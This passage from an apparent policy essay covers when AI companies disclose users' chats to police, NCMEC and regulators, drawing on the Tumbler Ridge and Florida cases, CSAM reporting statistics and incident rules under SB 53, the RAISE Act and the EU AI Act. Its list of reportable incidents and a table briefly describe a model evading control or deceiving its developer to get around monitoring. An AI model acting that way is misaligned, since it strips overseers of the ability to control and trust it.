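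The felony charge is harder to justify than the call. Florida's law covers threats that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person view them. The woman wrote to a machine, and as far as the public accounts show, the first people to read her messages were Anthropic's reviewers. Prosecutors could argue that she should have known staff might read them. Her lawyer could answer that a threat needs an audience, and that private writing doesn't become a threat because a company reads it.

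The threatened sheriff's office also made the arrest, and one of its detectives took over the case. The office may have been the only agency close enough to act quickly, but its own officers were the possible victims. Once the immediate danger had passed, another agency could have judged more neutrally how serious the threat was.

### What the law permits and what it requires

The US Stored Communications Act generally stops email and messaging services from handing over the content of customers' messages. An emergency exception lets a provider give relevant messages to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require providers to disclose anything, so under the Act Anthropic could report the woman in Florida and OpenAI could choose not to report the account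 in Canada.

The Act may not cover chatbots, since Congress wrote it for messages between people. OpenAI relied on the Act when trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed, but the judge rejected the claim that it applied to the shooter's accounts, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). If other courts decide the same about chatbot accounts in general, AI companies would not need the emergency exception to make a referral. Their own policies and other privacy laws would then be the main limits on what they tell the police.

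In many US states, therapists have a legal duty to act when a patient threatens violence. The duty goes back to a 1969 case in which a student in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

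In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist told the police about his patient's threat, but the patient still killed the woman he had threatened. A therapist may therefore also have to warn the person in danger. AI companies would find this much harder, because they often know a possible victim only as "my boss" or "the school", and a wrong guess would frighten a stranger. They also have less evidence for judging a threat than a therapist who has met the patient. Lior has nevertheless proposed a narrow duty for AI companies, modelled on *Tarasoff*, which courts would apply case by case.

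Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It must also hand over all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

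Article 18 doesn't require a threat to be imminent. A suspicion that a crime is likely to happen some day can be enough. If the Tumbler Ridge account had belonged to a user in France, a finding of "gun violence activity and planning" might have obliged OpenAI to report it, even though the company saw no imminent plan. That assumes private chats count as hosted material, which is still disputed. Article 18 also applies only once a company is aware of a possible threat, and doesn't require companies to search for threats.

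Canada's federal privacy law, PIPEDA, permits two kinds of disclosure that could cover a referral to the police. A company may disclose information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to. It may also disclose information to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. In an emergency disclosure, the company must tell the person the information is about, in writing and without delay, if they are alive. OpenAI's promises to Canada after the shooting, such as a direct line to Canadian police, were voluntary.

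California's AB 1988 would require a person to read the conversation after repeated threats against others, but it would let the company's own policy determine whether to refer the case to the police. Judges may create a duty to report before legislators do. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, other AI companies will conclude that failing to report a threat can cost them a great deal. A company that fears such lawsuits and faces no penalty for mistaken referrals has a reason to report too much.

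### What companies tell users about referrals

Users can learn what might lead to a referral only from what the companies publish. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents collected in October from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

The paper starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. It then examines when US rules let therapists, health services and communications providers break confidentiality to prevent harm. From this it develops eight criteria for referrals. A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a "recommended" criterion only adds protection.

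| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents say |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| An identifiable person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A person decides, based on facts in the conversation and on published factors | Required | Only OpenAI says that people decide, and no company lists the deciding facts |
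| The police receive only threats to others | Recommended | Only OpenAI says so |
| The company sends no more than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed, since companies can't do this |
| The company publishes its rules and later tells the user about the referral | Required for the rules, recommended for telling the user | Only OpenAI publishes both its procedure and its criteria, and no company says it tells users |

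OpenAI does best, but only if its safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy, which also allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property. OpenAI doesn't say which document takes precedence. Cheon and colleagues conclude that if the privacy policy does, no company has narrowed its referrals to threats against life or safety.

Anthropic's documents also leave the standard unclear. Its privacy policy allows it to share data to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", which could cover a plan to smash a shop window next month. Its policy on government requests makes an exception for "imminent physical harm or death". The Florida messages would meet either standard, but a user who makes a vaguer threat can't tell which one applies.

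The table describes what companies publish, and their practice may be better or worse. For example, Anthropic's reviewers read the Florida messages before reporting them, although the company doesn't promise this in its documents. Three of the study's authors did the scoring, and in the end all three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. Their baseline favours privacy, so a company may use a chat only to answer the user unless it can justify another use. Someone whose baseline favoured public safety might drop the requirement of an identifiable target.

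Regardless of that choice, all three authors found that none of the six companies commits to telling users when it volunteers their conversations to the police. But five have a general policy of telling users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta say they give this notice later if an emergency delays it. At these companies, users are therefore more likely to learn that the police asked for a conversation than that the company volunteered it.

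### OpenAI's count of referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific person, or how many led to an arrest.

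The number is large compared with the number of government requests OpenAI receives. According to OpenAI's own totals, governments sent it 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about 73 and 14 per quarter. If requests continued at that pace, OpenAI volunteered information nearly three times as often as governments asked it for content. The comparison is rough because one request can cover several accounts and a referral may contain only part of a conversation.

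Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the total how good the referrals are. If 46 percent of them concerned a real danger, as in the worked example earlier, about 108 of 200 would have sent the police after someone harmless, compared with 20 if 90 percent did. The total also leaves out cases like Tumbler Ridge, in which reviewers looked at an account and decided not to refer it. A useful count would include those cases and what the police found when they followed up the referrals.

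OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt "violent plots" and links to two news stories. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody. Court proceedings are still open, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty.

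He was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so this referral probably isn't one of the 200. It may have saved the boy's life, but it doesn't show how accurate the third quarter's referrals were.

The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, an investigator can't see whether ChatGPT had suggested the plan or was playing a character in a story. Cheon and colleagues want companies to send the minimum, and sending less text usually does protect privacy. A company should include the replies around each flagged message and leave out unrelated conversations.

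### Three views of when to call the police

Some people want the police, not the company, to judge whether a threat is credible. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The police can check facts that a reviewer in San Francisco can't, and they don't risk losing customers if they act.

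Others would limit referrals to imminent threats. OpenAI used such a rule in June 2025. Cheon and colleagues propose a version that also requires an identifiable target, with an exception if the conversation reveals concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon or scouting a location. Before any referral, a person would have to confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out.

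A third view is that private conversations should stay private. People describe things to a chatbot that they would never do, and criminal law doesn't punish thoughts. Fear of being watched also changes what people look up. After Edward Snowden revealed US mass surveillance in 2013, studies found fewer visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles and fewer searches for terms that might interest the government. Someone with violent thoughts who expects a visit from the police may stop talking about them, even to a system that might have calmed them down.

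| View | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Florida, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The police judge any plausible threat | Referral | Referral |
| Only imminent threats | No referral, by OpenAI's account | Referral |
| Imminent threats or concrete preparations | Depends on what the chats contain | Referral |
| Private conversations stay private | No referral | No referral |

The great strength of the first view is that the company would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account to the RCMP. But the police make mistakes too, as the campus officers did with Tarasoff's killer, and they make more when they receive thousands of weak tips. They may also respond far more harshly than the evidence justifies, and a company that reports a doubtful threat can't assume they will start by talking quietly with the person.

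Reporting only imminent threats to the police keeps the number of referrals small, but it fails in the most important case, where someone may plan an attack for months and never tell ChatGPT the date. Knowing the date is much more useful for deciding how quickly to call the police than for deciding whether to call.

Absolute privacy is hard to defend in the Florida case because it would have required Anthropic to do nothing after reading that someone with a new gun was about to attack a named building. Even therapists, whose work depends on confidentiality, may break it for less than this. The argument for privacy is more persuasive as a limit on what happens after the call. Cheon and colleagues suggest that a judge should have to approve any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. US law protects records of drug and alcohol treatment in a similar way.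 In Florida, deputies could still have gone to the woman's home and looked into the gun, but prosecutors would have needed a judge's permission before charging her for what she wrote.

The best rule for companies combines parts of all three views. A company should refer a user to the police when a trained reviewer has read the surrounding conversation and believes that the user intends to seriously hurt someone and has the means or has started preparing. It shouldn't require a date or a named victim. The pupil's question about the teacher's coffee has a victim and a method, but nothing outside the story suggests intent, so the reviewer would dismiss it. The company would send the Florida messages to the police within hours. The Tumbler Ridge account would probably qualify if the lawsuit's description of the flag is accurate, though reading the chats could change that assessment.

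Companies can also make each referral less harmful by telling the police how sure they are, what they don't know, and whether the user seems to be in a mental-health crisis, so that a trained crisis team can respond if one is available. Under the earlier decision rule, a gentler response means that companies need less confidence before calling, because a mistake would do less harm. Direct contacts with the police in each country, such as those O'Leary promised Canada, would save the time the Brazilian case spent passing through the FBI. If the threat reaches the provider through another company's application, the provider may know the user only by a code. It then needs an emergency contact at the developer who can say who and where the user is.

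Companies can respond to weaker signals without telling the police. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats with users who seem to be fixating on violence, and it may pause accounts after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These steps are reasonable for someone who is angry but has no plan. They shouldn't replace a police referral when the plan looks real, because the user can open another account, as the shooter in Tumbler Ridge did.

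### When to tell the user about a referral

A company shouldn't warn someone before it reports them to the police for threatening violence. In the Florida case, a warning would have told a person who said she had a new gun that deputies were on their way. She could have fled, hidden the gun or confronted them with it. OpenAI does warn users before it contacts their chosen friend about self-harm, but the friend is there to help, and the user agreed to the contact in advance.

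All users should know the general rule in advance, though. ChatGPT or Claude could tell a user who writes about hurting someone that staff may read the conversation and may contact the police if they think a life is in danger. If this notice appears whenever the subject comes up, it doesn't reveal whether the company is making a referral. A novelist can reply that the scene is fiction, and someone who uses the chatbot as a diary learns that it isn't private. Some people will stop writing about their anger, which is a loss, but they would have more reason to feel betrayed if they first learned the rule when the police contacted them.

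After the danger has passed, the company should normally tell the user that it reported them. The woman in Florida found out when deputies arrested her, but notice matters more to people the police looked into and quietly dropped. They may still be in a police database because of a short story or a bad joke, and they can't correct a record they don't know exists. Without notice, nobody outside the company and the police would hear about most mistaken referrals, so the company would face little pressure to make fewer.

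Cheon and colleagues recommend this notice rather than require it, partly because none of the US rules they compared obliges anyone to give it unprompted. Canada's emergency rule does require written notice, but without delay, which is probably too soon for a violent threat. US wiretap law is a better model. The people named in a wiretap order must generally receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but a judge can postpone it for good cause.

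AI companies rarely know when a danger has ended, so they could adopt a similar deadline. A company could plan to tell the user about the referral after 90 days and let the police know the date. If the police ask for a delay, they should give a reason in writing, and the company should review the delay every few months so that it doesn't become permanent because everyone has forgotten the case.

A notice to someone whose case came to nothing might read:

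> On 4 March, we gave your local police 12 messages from your conversation of 3 March, our replies, and your email address. A member of our staff had read the conversation and believed someone might be in danger. If we misunderstood, you can reply to this message, and we will review the case and send the police any correction. You can also ask the police what information they hold about you.

The company needs to keep that promise about corrections. If it reported a banned user to the police and the user then wins an appeal, it should tell the police that it no longer stands by the referral. This can't undo an arrest, but it may keep the mistaken referral from contributing to another one.

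In a few cases, the company is justified in never telling a user that it referred them to the police. Someone who threatened a former partner may respond to a notice by blaming the partner or seeing them as a threat. If the police or a victim-support service expects that a notice would put a person at risk, the company should withhold it for as long as the risk lasts, which may be forever. It should record the reason and let an independent reviewer check it. The ban email should not mention referrals, whether or not the company sends a notice later.

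## Reporting child sexual abuse material

Federal law requires a US company that discovers child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes such reports to the police. No other kind of flag on an individual user has such a clear rule about whom to tell.

### What the law requires

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report an apparent offence once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to one. A match with a known abuse image would normally count as actual knowledge, and so would a reviewer's judgement that a new image shows abuse. A classifier score that nobody has checked is more doubtful. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children into sexual activity. If someone only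 seems to be planning an offence involving abuse images, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

The provider must report to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, as soon as reasonably possible. A useful report contains the file, the time of the upload, the user's email address, and the IP address, which can reveal a rough location. But the provider decides what evidence to include and can lawfully send much less.

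After reporting, the provider must keep the contents of the report for a year, along with any easily accessible files that give context. NCMEC reviews the report and makes it available to police in the US or abroad. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure and up to $1 million for later ones. For smaller providers, the limits are $600,000 and $850,000.

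US law doesn't require anyone to look for child sexual abuse material. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, explain that if it did, courts could throw out the evidence. The US Constitution generally forbids the government to search people's private files without a warrant, and a company that searched on the government's orders would count as its agent. Companies therefore search voluntarily, and some hardly search at all. In 2023, Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267.

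The reporting duty may not cover every chatbot. Congress defined "provider" using two kinds of service from the Stored Communications Act, which a judge recently declined to apply to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's accounts. An AI company could argue on the same grounds that it has no duty to report, although OpenAI and Anthropic do report.

### How many reports AI companies make

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a Wired story from December 2025. It sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half, and made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

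This growth doesn't show that abuse increased at the same rate, because the companies also gained users and added tools that detect material they had previously missed. Of Anthropic's latest reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new abuse images.

Amazon reported far more than either company. The table uses the breakdown of AI-related reports for 2025 in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

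| What the reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Material sent by Amazon AI Services, with no information the police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt | more than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
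| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but the report doesn't make clear how | more than 133,000 |

In January 2026, Bloomberg found that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. For six months, many people had taken the reports as evidence of a very large number of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had scanned its AI training data and reported apparent matches with known images. It had also set its matching threshold so low that it got what it called "a high percentage of false positives".

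The form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a text prompt to a file in a training set. Amazon included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC couldn't check the files. Excluding Amazon's, about 330,000 reports remain, and NCMEC still couldn't tell what role AI had played in 40 percent of them.

### When the material appears in a developer's application

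If someone uploads an abuse image to the tutoring application from the earlier example, both OpenAI and the tutoring company may have to report it, because the duty falls on any provider that knows about the image. The law has no exception for a company whose supplier has already reported it.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company notifies developers when their users try to upload or generate child sexual abuse material, and gives them a chance to ban those users. OpenAI bans developers who let the problem persist. The notification could give a developer the knowledge that triggers its own duty to report, so whoever reads it needs to know what to do.

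Two reports on one image are useful because they contain different information. OpenAI may have only the image and a hashed code for the user. The request also reaches OpenAI from the tutoring company's server, so the IP address OpenAI sees may lead investigators to a data centre rather than to the user. The tutoring company can supply the account name, the email address and the user's own IP address. It could also include OpenAI's request ID to help investigators see that both reports concern the same upload.

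Developers can't assume that the model provider scans for child sexual abuse material. In 2025 Anthropic described scanning uploads to its own products and wrote that its third-party partners "maintain their own screening and detection systems".

In guidance published in November 2026, OpenAI recommends that developers register with NCMEC or a local hotline in advance, link every upload to a user, send safety identifiers and keep records that police may later ask for. They should also decide who reviews a suspected image, who handles urgent cases and who can close an account. If a child is in immediate danger, the developer should contact emergency services.

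Developers whose products handle images should consider hash matching, which small companies can get through free or simplified programmes. OpenAI's ordinary moderation tool can't replace it, because the tool's category for sexual content about minors covers only text.

OpenAI calls the guidance a starting point and not legal advice. Few two-person companies will do everything on the list, but all should at least register and link uploads to users. Without that link, they could find an abuse image and be unable to tell the police who sent it.

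### Report quality and overloaded police

Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms. The number of reports overwhelmed officers, but the main problem was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe one person uploading one image, and officers could not tell from the reports which would lead to someone who was abusing a child and which would lead nowhere.

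Estimates of the share of US reports that lead to an arrest ranged from 5 to 7.6 percent. This share doesn't measure how accurate the reports are, because a correct report can still lead to no arrest, for example when police can't identify the user or don't have time to try.

Companies caused some of the difficulty by leaving out important information in their reports or getting it wrong. They also reported memes, often without ticking the box for a suspected meme. These memes can be illegal images that people share as jokes or in outrage.

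Police may also face a delay if software reported the file without human review, because some courts require them to get a warrant before viewing it. If an employee has already viewed the file, police can generally view it without one. Human review by the company can therefore speed up an investigation, but repeated exposure to such material can harm reviewers' mental health.

NCMEC can't freely tell companies how to write better reports. An influential court decision treated NCMEC as part of the government or as the government's agent, so it worries that detailed instructions could make a company's search look like a government search.

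Reporting has improved in some ways. The number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 21.3 million in 2025, partly because NCMEC began letting platforms combine reports about the same viral image. Congress extended the preservation period from 90 days to a year, which helps investigators who take months to reach a case. In 2022, NCMEC classed 49 percent of reports as actionable. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 18.8 million referrals with enough information for the police and 4.5 million reports that lacked it or concerned images already reported many times. The share of usable reports therefore appears to have risen substantially, though the comparison is rough because the two 2025 figures add up to more than the total number of reports.

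Some companies, including AI companies, still send poor reports. More than a tenth of the industry's reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC named twelve companies that had more than half their reports lack this information, including Amazon AI Services, Character.AI's parent company and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

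### A father's photographs

In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a groin infection. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and the father took them on his phone, which copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Google disabled the father's account two days after he took the pictures and later reported him to NCMEC.

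The father lost his email, contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. Police obtained warrants for his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that he had committed no crime but couldn't reach him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. He learned about the investigation from a letter ten months after he took the flagged photographs. He sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore his account.

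This case involved stored photographs, but a parent could also send the same picture to ChatGPT or Claude and ask whether the child needs a doctor. Hash matching would not normally flag a new family photograph. A classifier might flag it, and a reviewer who saw only the picture might agree. Reviewers should read the surrounding messages before reporting, because those would show why the parent took the picture.

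U.S. law protects companies from lawsuits and criminal charges over their reports, with exceptions such as intentional misconduct and actual malice. A company can therefore be punished for knowingly failing to report but rarely for reporting an innocent person. Protection for honest mistakes is reasonable, since companies might otherwise hesitate to report real abuse. But an innocent user then has to rely on the company to correct its mistake, and Google didn't do that even after the police had cleared the father.

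### What users are told

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it reports and bans any user who attempts to generate or upload child sexual abuse material. But under the new ChatGPT warnings, as Newsroom America describes them, a report is only a possibility, and only after repeated violations. The two statements may concern different behaviour, but users can't easily tell whether a first attempt will lead to a report.

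Neither statement includes a promise to tell a reported user individually. The law limits what a company may say, though less clearly than the rules for banks. A company may disclose the information in its report only to NCMEC, to the police or in response to legal process. That seems to rule out sending the user a copy. It is less clear whether the law also forbids telling the user that a report exists, so a company should get legal advice before telling them.

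Keeping the individual report secret achieves little if the company bans the user immediately and has publicly promised to report every case, because banned users can guess that they were reported. The ban notice could therefore state the general policy and invite the user to explain the image. As with a police referral, the company should correct its report if the appeal succeeds. Preserving the account's data for the full year would also keep the evidence an innocent user needs.

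### Could the same rule work for threats of violence?

The argument for copying this rule is that companies would no longer decide whether to report. If a similar law had covered violent threats, and OpenAI's reviewers had judged the Tumbler Ridge account a credible threat, the company's leaders could not lawfully have overruled them.

However, most abuse images that companies report are easier to recognise than a threat. About 84 percent of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026 came from hash matches. NCMEC's staff review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. Possessing the image is generally a crime whatever the user intended. No such list could exist for threats, because "I'm going to kill him" can be a plan, a line of dialogue or an angry complaint.

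The contrast is weaker for new images. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies have to estimate whether these show abuse, and the father's photographs show how a reviewer can get that wrong. But a reviewer can at least examine an image, whereas assessing a threat requires predicting what someone will do. Congress made the same distinction in section 2258A, which requires reports of apparent offences but leaves reports of planned ones involving abuse images optional.

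The 2024 expansion of mandatory reporting to enticement and trafficking is a partial test of how such a duty works when recognising the crime usually depends on context. Online platforms reported suspected child sex trafficking 8,480 times in 2023 and 105,877 times in 2025. NCMEC sees the higher figure as a more realistic picture of the crime. Mandatory reporting produced more reports, but the totals don't show how many were accurate or how many children they helped.

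For threats, the number of reports could quickly become unmanageable. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a week and has the error rates in the earlier worked example. Reporting every flag would produce about 52 million reports a year, more than twice what the CyberTipline received in 2025, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be right. If reviewers checked the flags first, they would still send nearly a million reports a year, more than half of them about harmless people. The regional task forces that investigate online crimes against children received about 909,000 reports in 2023, and their officers were already struggling to decide which ones mattered.

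Parts of the system would still be useful without a duty to report every threat. A national centre could take referrals that companies choose to make, find the right police force and record what happened to each case. It could also require a standard form that includes the surrounding conversation, the reviewer's reasons and any sign that the text is fiction. Companies should still call the police directly when someone may be about to attack, because even a short delay at the centre could be too long.

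## Telling regulators about incidents and totals

The police and NCMEC receive reports about particular users. A regulator instead needs to find out whether a company's AI model or its safeguards have failed, and it can usually do that without knowing who any user is. Laws in California, New York and the EU therefore require companies to report certain incidents, and California will also require some totals. None of these laws requires a company to report an interaction just because it was flagged.

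### Why a flag is rarely an incident

In these laws, an incident is an event, usually a serious harm that an AI model or system helped to cause, so a suspicion alone does not count.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the bar very high. It covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

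- Someone steals, alters or gets into the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
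- The developer loses control of the model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting probably wouldn't qualify under any of them, because it had fewer than 50 victims and nothing made public so far suggests that ChatGPT acted outside anyone's control.

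The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. A single death or serious harm to one person's health is a "serious incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The same applies to serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

The table applies both definitions to some examples. New York's results would probably match California's, since the two states define catastrophic risk the same way.

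| What happens | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags the pupil's question about the coffee, and a reviewer dismisses it | No | No |
| A user asks how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses | No | No |
| A user follows a model's wrong advice about a medicine and dies | Probably not | Yes |
| Hackers steal a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Yes, under the Code of Practice for the largest models |
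| A model hides its actions from its developer during real use, making a catastrophe more likely | Yes | Only if it also leads to serious harm or a security breach |
| A user releases a pathogen with a model's expert help, and 60 people become seriously ill | Yes | Yes |

A flag could be the first evidence in several of these cases, but the company doesn't have to report until it can connect the flag to a harm and the harm to its model. The nerve agent request may well deserve a call to the police, but it isn't an incident, because the safeguard worked.

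After a real incident, regulators most need to know whether the company had a warning and ignored it. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the company was using the model internally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. A company could provide all four without mentioning that its classifier had flagged the user 20 times. Both states should add a question about earlier flags and what the company did about them.

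### Deadlines and recipients

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Companies will report to a new office called DIGIT in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show they comply, sets the reporting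 deadlines in days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer to DIGIT | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In California, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | As above |
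| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, under the Code of Practice | Provider of a very large model to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious security breach, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | In force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

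The two dates for Article 73 come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026 that postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 73 has little practical effect until then. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for Article 55, so a company like OpenAI already has to report a death its model contributed to, while the maker of an exam-marking system does not yet have to.

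All the EU deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it may send an incomplete report first. The Code also calls for an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the attorney general announced a special unit to enforce it.

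AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). One incident could soon require reports to three states and the EU, on different forms and with different deadlines.

### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. No such bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, so companies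 should prepare for New York's January date.

Both states have also planned for a federal reporting rule. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a company that declares it will follow that standard also complies with SB 53. New York has a similar option, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that the company must still send the state a copy of each report. New York's version is better for the state, which would otherwise depend on the federal government to tell it about incidents.

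### Who can read the reports

The public can't read individual incident reports in either state. California exempts them from its public records law, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The EU's authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

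There are good reasons to keep these reports secret. A report might explain how a model got past its controls, which would help anyone trying to make it happen again, and a company that expects its report to be published will write as little as it can. But secrecy also removes public pressure that might prevent the next incident. To partly make up for this, California must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027, and New York from 2028. If California receives only three reports in a year, though, the public will learn almost nothing from the total. A short description of each incident, without the company's name or the technical details, would be far more useful.

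In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would let a state without its own law learn about an incident that also affects its residents.

### When 14 flags become one incident

Suppose it is January 2028, when all of these laws should apply, and schools in Ireland, California and New York use the tutoring application from the earlier example. The application can now mark homework and post worksheets to class pages. Because it marks homework, it is likely to count as high-risk in the EU.

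On Monday 10 January, the model provider's classifier flags 14 conversations in nine schools for chemical risk. The pupils are all asking about an experiment that mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. Reviewers recognise the questions as homework and dismiss the flags one at a time, which is reasonable given what each reviewer can see.

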